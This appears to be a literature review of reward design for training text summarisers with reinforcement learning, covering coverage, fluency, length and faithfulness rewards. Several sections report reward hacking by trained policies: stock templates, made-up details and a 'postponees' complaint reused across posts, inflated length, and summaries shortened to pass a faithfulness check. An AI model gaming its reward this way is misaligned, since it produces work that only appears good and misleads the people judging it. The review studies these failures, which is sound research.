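The choice of summariser may matter as much as the reward. *A Proposal* (Ye and Simpson, 2021), an earlier plan for this work, reported that PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, scored 0.089 on Timeline17 without reinforcement learning. BART scored 0.085 with the full reward, although the two experiments used different clustering methods. On the version of the score that counts word pairs, BART with the full reward scored higher, at 0.023 against 0.019.

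The proposal also let users list words and dates to exclude, and similarity to an excluded word would lower the reward. The later system kept only the keywords to include.

### Asking readers to mark word pairs

Before APRIL, P.V.S and Meyer (2017), in *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries*, had already let readers say exactly what they wanted. Their system shows a summary, and the reader marks its important word pairs. The program gives those pairs a high weight and the other pairs in the summary a weight of zero, then builds a new summary. It chooses source sentences by solving

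maximise: sum of the weights of all different word pairs in the summary

subject to: length of summary ≤ limit

This formula gives no extra score for repetition. Suppose "dam repairs" has a weight of 5 and "evacuation order" a weight of 4. Two sentences about dam repairs score 5 together, because each word pair counts only once, while one sentence on each subject scores 9. The cosine similarities in Ye and Simpson's reward lack this property, which is one reason the reward needs a separate penalty for repetition.

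In the method's simplest form, a reader can mark only word pairs that appear in a summary, so if no summary mentions the evacuation, the reader cannot ask for it. P.V.S and Meyer therefore tested a version that first favours sentences with word pairs the reader has not yet judged. Letting readers type in their own keywords would avoid the problem more directly.

After ten rounds on DUC'04, that version raised ROUGE-2 from 0.090 to 0.180, about three quarters of the way to the highest score any choice of sentences could reach (0.212). The simulated reader had marked an average of 14 word pairs per cluster. On a German collection with summaries of about 500 words, the same version needed nearly 300 marks. Marking whole phrases instead of word pairs cut the number of marks by more than a third on DUC'04, with almost no loss in ROUGE-2.

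The simulated reader marked exactly the word pairs that appeared in a reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a generated summary shares with the same reference. The test therefore shows that the program can use perfect feedback, and the score would probably be lower with human readers. At the marking speed in Gao and colleagues' study, ten rounds would take about 17 minutes, compared with seven minutes for ten of APRIL's comparisons.

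The formula has no fluency term. Like APRIL, the system copies complete sentences, so the grammar is mostly sound, but a sentence may make no sense without the sentences around it.

### Testing whether a summary reveals the keywords

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, turned keyword coverage into a fill-in-the-blanks test. A program blanks out the 15 words with the highest TF-IDF scores everywhere they occur in an article. A version of BERT then tries to fill in the blanks with the help of the summary:

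coverage = (share of blanks filled correctly with the summary) − (share filled correctly without it)

The subtraction removes credit for words that BERT can guess from the rest of the article. With the reference summaries for CNN/DailyMail, BERT filled 72.6% of the blanks correctly. It filled 33.4% without any summary, so the references have a coverage score of 0.392. The first 46 words of an article, about the length of a reference summary, score 0.315. A summary can therefore earn credit for expressing the content in new words.

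A policy trained only on coverage would have no reason to use correct grammar, so Laban and colleagues added a fluency score from GPT-2, based on a scaled version of its loss:

reward = 5 × coverage + 1 × fluency

Even then, the policy sometimes gave every article during training a summary of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", with keywords filling the gaps. These sentences were grammatical and earned some coverage points, but they were often false. Laban and colleagues added a two-point penalty for any pattern that appeared in more than half of the last 100 summaries, and similar penalties for repeated three-word sequences and unfinished sentences. A coverage of 0.4 is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, so one penalty could cancel it.

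The final summaries scored 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency, both slightly higher than the human-written references (0.392 and 0.612). Because training had rewarded these same scores, the first author checked 200 summaries from each of three systems by hand, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Summaries with an ungrammatical sentence | Summaries with inaccurate information | Average length of copied passages |
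|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop, no reference summaries | 18% | 24% | 7.8 words |
| Bottom-Up, trained on references | 15% | 31% | 14.8 words |
| Pointer-Generator, trained on references | 7% | 11% | 25.2 words |

Nearly one in five Summary Loop summaries contained bad grammar, even though their average fluency score was higher than that of the references. Laban and colleagues explain that a language model gives high scores to likely word sequences, which are not always grammatical. Grammatical text can also score low. A human-written headline about the football club Monaco and its "giant Brazilian Naldo" scored only 0.16 for fluency, while a plainer headline about Carlos Ghosn scored 0.75. Ye and Simpson's fluency reward also uses GPT-2's loss, so it probably has similar errors.

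The fill-in-the-blanks test could measure what the timeline experiments left out if a program blanked out the terms a reader had asked for. The score would then show whether the summary contained enough information to recover those terms. Laban and colleagues suggest similarly blanking out all the numbers in financial documents.

### Covering every document in a cluster

Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, wanted summaries to draw on all the documents in a cluster. For each document, they calculate the share of the summary's words that belong to phrases also found in that document. They then divide the mean of these shares by their standard deviation:

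evenness = mean share ÷ standard deviation of the shares

coverage reward = ((evenness of summary − evenness of reference) ÷ evenness of summary) × (length of summary ÷ length of reference)

total reward = ROUGE-L + β × coverage reward

Suppose a summary's shares for three documents are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the evenness is 4. A second summary with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.17, so its evenness is 2.3. If the reference has an evenness of 2 and all the texts are equally long, the first summary gets a coverage reward of 0.5 and the second gets only 0.13.

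This differs from the usual sense of coverage because the formula measures how much of the summary comes from each document rather than how much of the important information the summary includes. It would also reward a summary for giving equal space to a document with little to add. The reader cannot specify keywords, and no reward targets fluency directly, although ROUGE-L compares the text with a fluent reference.

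Parnell and colleagues started from a model already trained on reference summaries and tested two ways of using the reward. Adding coverage slightly lowered ROUGE-1 on Multi-News with a basic reinforcement learning method, but raised it from 47.05 to 47.23 with RELAX, a method that makes training less noisy. Adding coverage with RELAX also raised METEOR, a score that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word, from 29.98 to 30.53.

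On a second collection, WCEP, rewarding coverage raised METEOR from 30.57 to 32.21 but lowered ROUGE-L from 33.13 to 32.37. Training also had to stop early, because on Multi-News 1,000 examples gave the best results, while 2,000 left the average ROUGE score slightly below where it started. These small gains on automatic scores do not show whether readers would notice the difference.

### Keywords and fluency since 2025

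Recent systems still use rewards for keywords. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) describes a summariser for long documents with images, trained with GRPO and four rule-based rewards. Keyword coverage has half the total weight because missing key information was the most common failure in early tests.

The keyword reward is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a source has ten key facts and a summary contains eight keywords, six of which match those facts, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.67. Adding irrelevant keywords lowers precision, so the policy cannot improve its score by naming everything. But a bare list of the ten correct keywords would get a perfect score. Training also includes a drift penalty, which should discourage such lists because the original model is unlikely to write them.

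It is less clear whether a reward needs to penalise both missing and unnecessary topics. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* tested this on Multi-News. The topic-guided summariser had a ROUGE-1 of 40.7 with a reward for covering the sources' topics, 41.0 with a reward for avoiding other topics, and 40.4 with both. However, combining the rewards gave the highest ROUGE-2, so neither reward alone was clearly better than the combination.

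These rewards take their keywords or topics from the source, which does not help a reader with unusual interests. Aspect-based summarisation instead summarises whichever aspect of a text the reader requests. *Aspect-Based Summarization with Self-Aspect Retrieval Enhanced Generation* (Feng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this without a special reward. Its program finds the passages most relevant to the requested aspect, deletes the rest, and gives what remains to a language model. The summary is then less likely to stray from that aspect, but the model cannot use relevant information that the program deleted by mistake.

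This approach is practical because a large language model can already write a readable summary from instructions. Feng and colleagues list its problems as sensitivity to the prompt, limits on input length, and invented content, but not poor grammar. Together with the early tests of *MMLDSum-LLM*, this suggests that fluency is no longer the main weakness of language models, at least in English, though neither list of problems measures fluency.

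Developers still include language quality when they collect preferences. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) contains a prompt for a language model that judges summaries. The prompt lists the same four qualities that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated, and it defines coherence partly as being free of English errors.

Training can still make a fluent model less fluent. The policy that Lee and colleagues trained on AI preferences in 2023 sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and a strong reward for keywords could encourage lists. A drift penalty is probably a better safeguard than GPT-2's loss for a modern summariser. GPT-2 is a much weaker model from 2019, and rewarding text to which it assigns a high probability could penalise good but unusual wording, as happened with the Monaco headline.

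## Why do learned rewards mishandle length, accuracy and repetition?

A reward model learns from human comparisons of particular summaries, and its scores are most reliable for similar text. The summariser is then trained to produce whatever scores highest, which can include kinds of text that no labeller has judged. Some of this text is good, but some scores highly only because the reward model overrates it. Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the score so far that people find the summaries worse.

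### Pushing a policy too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of their reward model. They trained several policies against it with drift penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with the references. The team then compared how often the reward model predicted each policy's summaries would win with how often labellers preferred them.

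The table shows how far four policies trained against this reward model drifted from the supervised model. The last column gives the KL divergence as an average change per token, assuming a 48-token summary.

| Drift penalty (β) | KL divergence | Typical change in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 8% more likely |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 22% more likely |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 49% more likely |
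| – | 250 | about 180 times as likely |

With light optimisation against the reward model, labellers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, their preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually it declined as the prediction rose. OpenAI adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. Few human-written summaries score higher, so the reward model had little good text from which to learn what a higher score should mean.

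The policy with a divergence of 250 produced very strange summaries. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", described the harm to his fitness, and ended with a profane plea to change a "policy". Neither the stubborn delay nor the policy was in the post.

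The policy used much the same text for other posts. It also accused a landlord and an employee of stubbornly "postponeeing" things, and several summaries mentioned a "reasonable compromise". A complaint, its consequences and a plea for help would suit many Reddit posts about relationships, so the reward model had probably learned to score each element highly. But labellers compared summaries of one post at a time, so their choices could not reflect repetition across posts. Unlike a score for a single summary, the Summary Loop's penalty for patterns that recur across articles can detect this kind of repetition.

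KL divergence is only an indirect measure of how much optimisation has damaged the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had a higher KL divergence. Choosing the best of 512 summaries corresponds to a divergence of only 5.2. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another, so developers need people to judge where quality starts to fall.

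New comparisons can correct some of the errors that a policy exploits. For the next reward model, the team added more than 9,000 comparisons that included summaries from the policies with divergences of 9.4 and 19.0. The final small policy had a divergence of about 19, and labellers still preferred its summaries to the references. But the published test of over-optimisation covers only the earlier reward model, so it does not show how much further the new comparisons let a policy diverge before its summaries got worse.

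### Testing the reward model on altered summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their final reward models on pairs of summaries in which one should clearly be better. The table shows how often each model gave that summary the higher score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
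| Post's first three sentences | The same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Post's title | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference for an embarrassing story | The reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Summary that a labeller improved and lengthened | The summary before editing | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Summary that a labeller improved and shortened | The summary before editing | 63.6% | 66.0% |

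Both reward models were good at detecting reversed roles, an error that ROUGE-1 would miss. They were less reliable on repetition and stock phrases. The larger model preferred a summary that gave the title twice 42% of the time, far more often than the smaller one did. The supervised models probably produced few such summaries, so labellers had few chances to reject them.

The "What should I do?" test used a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller model preferred the summary with the unnecessary question about two thirds of the time. Many posts in the wider collection do ask for advice, so a closing question often indicates a good summary. The smaller model had apparently learned to favour these questions without learning that they only suit posts that ask for advice.

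The last two rows show a bias towards length. Other labellers preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. The larger reward model matched them on longer edits but was ten points less accurate on shorter ones. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shorter edits (62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people), but the gap is similar.

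### How a small preference for length grows

When people prefer a summary that is both longer and more informative, the reward model may learn to reward length instead of information. Length is also easier to detect, because judging coverage requires working out which facts matter.

The reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference for longer summaries. When both summaries came from the larger preference-trained policy, labellers chose the longer one 55.8% of the time, and the larger reward model did so 59.8% of the time. The difference is small, but training can amplify it. If each extra token adds 0.02 to the reward, three extra tokens add 0.06 and raise the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 51%, while forty add 0.8 and raise it to 69%. The reward model has to score summaries that much longer even though the comparisons may contain almost no evidence about them.

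*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports similar growth in length even without a separate reward model. In its Reddit data, preferred summaries were only 8% longer than rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2. A model trained on these comparisons with DPO wrote summaries about twice as long. Weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model led to longer text.

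DPO still learns a reward implicitly, with β × ln(p ÷ q) as the score. Park and colleagues found that this score had a weak relationship with length, or none, on the texts in the comparisons, but that length accounted for 30 to 46% of its variation on the trained policies' own outputs. A developer who checked the reward only on the original comparisons would have missed most of the bias.

### Controlling length during training

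Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α for each token from the reward that the policy maximises. With the same steps that lead to the DPO loss, this gives

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) − β × ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + α × (length₁ − length₂))

Subscript 1 again marks the preferred summary. The penalty has a plus sign because the new term attributes part of the labeller's choice to length, which leaves the policy less to learn from that choice.

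Suppose α is 0.05 and training has just begun, so both logarithms are zero. If the preferred summary is ten tokens longer, the new term is 0.5 and the formula gives that summary a 62% chance of winning. The slope of the loss then has magnitude 0.38, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred summary is ten tokens shorter, its predicted chance is 38% and the magnitude is 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from a pair when the preferred summary is the shorter one.

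The length penalty kept summaries much closer to the supervised model's length. GPT-4 compared 256 summaries from each policy with those that labellers had preferred. The penalty lowered the win rate slightly, but not significantly, and GPT-4 may have underrated the shorter summaries because it tends to favour longer text. The benefit was clearer when summaries were the same length. A policy with a length penalty and a weak drift penalty had a win rate nearly 15 points higher than one whose strong drift penalty kept its summaries equally short. Restricting length directly left the policy freer to improve in other ways.

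Newer evidence on summaries is limited. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations for being about as long as the reference. Adding this reward to two rewards for similarity to the reference raised ROUGE-1 from 58.0 to 58.5 for a small model and from 58.8 to 59.1 for a larger one. These differences are tiny, and the evaluation reports similarity scores but not summary lengths. Matching the reference's length also suits a reader only if the reference was the right length for them.

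### Why can a false statement win a comparison?

When judges miss a false statement because they have not checked the source, they compare the summaries on other qualities. They may even prefer a summary because of a false detail, since a specific name or number looks informative.

Suppose one of two summaries reads better but contains a false statement. Judges who don't check it score it 1 point higher than the other and choose it 73% of the time. Judges who do check score it 2 points lower and choose it 12% of the time. If 30% of judges check, the false summary is chosen in 55% of comparisons, and it would be chosen more often than not as long as fewer than about 38% checked. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn to favour the false summary, even though every judge may dislike false statements.

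Checking summaries for accuracy has also become harder. Feng, Fan and colleagues observe in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization* that large language models make fewer silly mistakes than older summarisers but more sophisticated ones. The models may add a false detail, generalise too far, or claim that one event caused another when the article only reports both.

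Even labellers who read the source may prefer an inaccurate summary, because they also have to weigh accuracy against coverage. In one Reddit post, a woman worried that she might cry while shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left, and also described trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but nothing else. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate a hard case, so it is weak evidence of how often labellers prefer inaccurate summaries.

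### A reward for statements that the source supports

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, replaced overall preferences with a reward for faithfulness. A text entails a statement if the statement follows from it. Researchers had already trained classifiers to recognise entailment, so this reward needed neither reference summaries nor new human judgements. It was

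reward = (1 − α) × ln(probability that the article entails the summary) − α × ln(p ÷ q)

where p and q are the summary's probabilities under the policy and the supervised model, and α sets the balance between faithfulness and the drift penalty. If the classifier gives a summary a 90% chance of being entailed, the first logarithm is −0.11. At 10%, it is −2.30. Summaries that the classifier considers probably false therefore lose much more reward than those it considers slightly doubtful.

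The main experiment used BBC news articles, with each article's first sentence removed to serve as the reference. That sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates these references learns to add unsupported details. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per system, and the table shows the share of "yes" answers for the 11-billion-parameter systems.

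| Summaries | Supported by the article | Covers the important information | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Supervised model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised model, unsupported references removed | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The entailment reward doubled the share of supported summaries. It also improved the other two qualities, which training did not directly reward. Removing bad references helped much less, even though it used the same classifier.

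Part of the improvement came from stating less. With α = 0.1, the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training of the α = 0.2 policy. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which two people had been arrested, and in 13 it had used a broader description. A smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references. A source can easily support a summary that contains almost nothing, so a faithfulness reward needs something to protect coverage.

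The classifier was also far more lenient than people. It accepted 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries and 94.7% of the most faithful policy's, while people accepted 27.3% and 56.6%. Both acceptance rates rose by about 30 points, so the policy's improvement was at least partly real. In 28 of the 39 summaries that most judges considered unsupported, the policy had added a small detail such as a name, number or job title. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, but the article did not give his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied partly on facts it had learned elsewhere, so training did not discourage them.

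Roit and colleagues also scored the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' policy had written.

| Reddit summaries | Entailed, according to the classifier | Separate question-based faithfulness score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues' supervised model | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Stiennon and colleagues' policy | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| Policy trained on entailment | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 |

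Training on overall preferences produced longer summaries that were about as faithful as a supervised model's. Staying as faithful at greater length could still be an achievement, because a longer summary has more statements that could be wrong. Labellers in the original project had also rated the preference-trained policy as more accurate than its own supervised baseline. The entailment-trained policy's lead on the first measure is partly circular, because training had rewarded that measure, but the policy also led on the separate score.

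### Combining several imperfect checks

When a single classifier supplies the reward, the summariser does not learn to avoid errors that the classifier misses. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) therefore combined several automatic measures of accuracy in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They argue that each measure is unreliable alone, but that together they catch more kinds of error. They use the combined scores to judge which of two summaries is more accurate, and train the summariser on these preferences.

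The two summaries in a pair come from the same source and have similar wording, because the program varies only how the model picks its next words. If the summaries differ by only a few words, those words probably made one more accurate. A preference between two very different summaries could instead reflect length, style or content.

Combining measures could help. Suppose three measures each pick the more accurate summary 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). All three agree on 37% of pairs, and on those they are right 93% of the time (0.343 ÷ 0.370), so a developer could get much cleaner training data by keeping only the unanimous pairs. The benefit disappears if the measures make the same mistakes, for example if three classifiers all accept O'Malley's missing job title.

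Ye and colleagues report that the method improves factual consistency. It removes the need for people to judge accuracy, but training still does not discourage errors that every measure misses.

### A dialogue summariser with mixed rewards

Conversations make faithfulness harder, because a summariser must track who proposed, refused or promised something. Mei and colleagues first had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, write out its reasoning about each conversation, and trained smaller models to imitate that reasoning before summarising. They then used GRPO with the reward

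reward = 1 × BERTScore + 0.5 × ROUGE + 0.3 × length score + 1 × principle score

BERTScore compares the encodings of words in the summary with those in the reference. The principle score uses a language model to assess coverage (40%), understanding of implied attitudes and motives (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%).

The table shows results on short English chats. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that a separate classifier labelled as supported by the chat. The last column comes from another model, which predicts human preferences.

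| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | – | 0.755 | 0.497 |
| Without reasoning or principle score | 48.9 | 0.666 | 0.444 |
| Without reasoning, with principle score | 47.4 | 0.796 | 0.556 |
| With reasoning, without principle score | 50.8 | 0.685 | 0.488 |
| With reasoning and principle score | 49.8 | 0.835 | 0.668 |

The principle score improved faithfulness much more than reasoning did, but it slightly lowered ROUGE. The first three rewards all favour similarity to the reference, so without the principle score, nothing directly rewarded the policy for being more faithful than its training data.

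These results call for caution, first because no people judged the summaries. Mei and colleagues also left out the principle score on the Chinese conversations because their faithfulness classifier could not handle Chinese, so the main result comes from a single collection. The tables may also contain mistakes. Six GPT models have identical ROUGE and BERTScore results on the Chinese and English collections, which is practically impossible. Three of the four gains from the principle score in the last two columns are 0.1300, 0.1500 and 0.1800, which would be an unusual coincidence.

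### Separate scores for separate qualities

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether separate scores are better than a single score. They collected 13 models' summaries of news, medical papers, meetings and other sources, and had language models score them in four ways. They built 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries from each set of scores, and used DPO to train the same model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on each set of pairs.

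The most detailed feedback checked summaries piece by piece:

- Faithfulness: the share of the summary's sentences that the source supports.
- Coverage: the share of the source's key facts that the summary contains.
- Conciseness: the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

This definition of conciseness penalises padding, not length, so a long summary can get full marks if every sentence is useful.

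Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked summaries of 70 documents from each system.

| Feedback used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| One overall score from a small model | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| One overall score from a large model | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Three scores from the large model | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Three scores from the large model, piece by piece | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

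All three qualities improved most with the piece-by-piece feedback. The gain came from replacing a general impression with a check of each sentence and fact, since splitting one score into three barely changed the average (0.820 and 0.819).

The choice of training pairs helps explain this. When the feedback consisted of three general scores, almost any summary by a large language model scored high, so older summarisers had written 81% of the rejected summaries. With piece-by-piece checks, the older summarisers' share fell to 31%. The policy then had to learn to tell good summaries from flawed ones by similarly fluent models, not just new models from old ones.

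Song and colleagues also trained the model on one quality at a time. These scores come from an automatic version of the same checks, so they favour the trained systems somewhat.

| Quality used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Coverage | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
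| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

The clearest conflict was between coverage and conciseness. Training on conciseness alone cut coverage by 0.09. Training on coverage alone slightly lowered faithfulness, probably because each extra fact is another chance to make a mistake. Faithfulness and conciseness improved together, as they had for Roit and colleagues, perhaps because removing doubtful sentences also removes padding. Training on the average of the three raised all of them, and faithfulness was only 0.011 lower than when training on faithfulness alone.

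However, an average score can hide a serious loss. Song and colleagues tried KTO, a method that learns from summaries labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Its average score was 0.730, nearly the same as DPO's 0.735, but faithfulness fell during training to 0.809. A large gain in conciseness offset that loss in the average.

They also fitted a reward model to the detailed feedback and trained a policy on it with PPO. The policy scored 0.619, compared with 0.632 without any training. They suspect that the reward model, which was the same size as the summariser, could not predict the scores accurately. Useful feedback can therefore lose its value when a policy learns from it through a reward model, though a better reward model might have preserved more of that value.

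### Better overall judgements or separate rewards?

An overall judgement can take account of things that no formula lists. A careful reader, unlike a fixed formula, can recognise that a wrong name is trivial in one summary but ruins another. Training may also sacrifice any quality missing from a list of separate rewards. Better judges seem to make a real difference. In Song and colleagues' human evaluation, training on an overall score from the small model lowered faithfulness, while training on one from the large model raised all three qualities.

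Separate rewards are most useful for faults that a general reading misses, such as errors that a reader would find by checking every sentence against the source. Separate rewards also let developers change the weight of one quality without collecting all the judgements again. The main obstacle to human checks is cost. Song and colleagues cite more than $30,000 for detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each, which makes automatic checks attractive despite their errors.

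The weights can be misleading, though. If all the scores in Mei and colleagues' reward use the same scale, the principle score makes up 36% of the total (1 ÷ 2.8), and faithfulness is a fifth of that, or about 7%. Under GRPO, a quality's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group of summaries. It has no effect if all the summaries score the same, whatever its weight, but it can dominate despite a small weight if the scores vary widely.

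A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a summary that scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.5 for coverage and 0.7 for conciseness averages 0.73. A summary with one false sentence in five scores only 0.8 for faithfulness, but with 0.8 for coverage and 0.7 for conciseness it averages 0.77 and ranks higher. That ranking may be acceptable for summaries of a film, but not for summaries of a patient's records.

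Combining the two approaches is probably better than choosing one. A program could first reject summaries that contain unsupported statements or obvious repetition, then use overall preferences to choose among the rest. Extra coverage could no longer make up for a false sentence, and readers would still decide what a good summary includes. The first step would depend on the accuracy of its checks, and the second would have to reward coverage enough to stop the policy from passing those checks by writing almost nothing.
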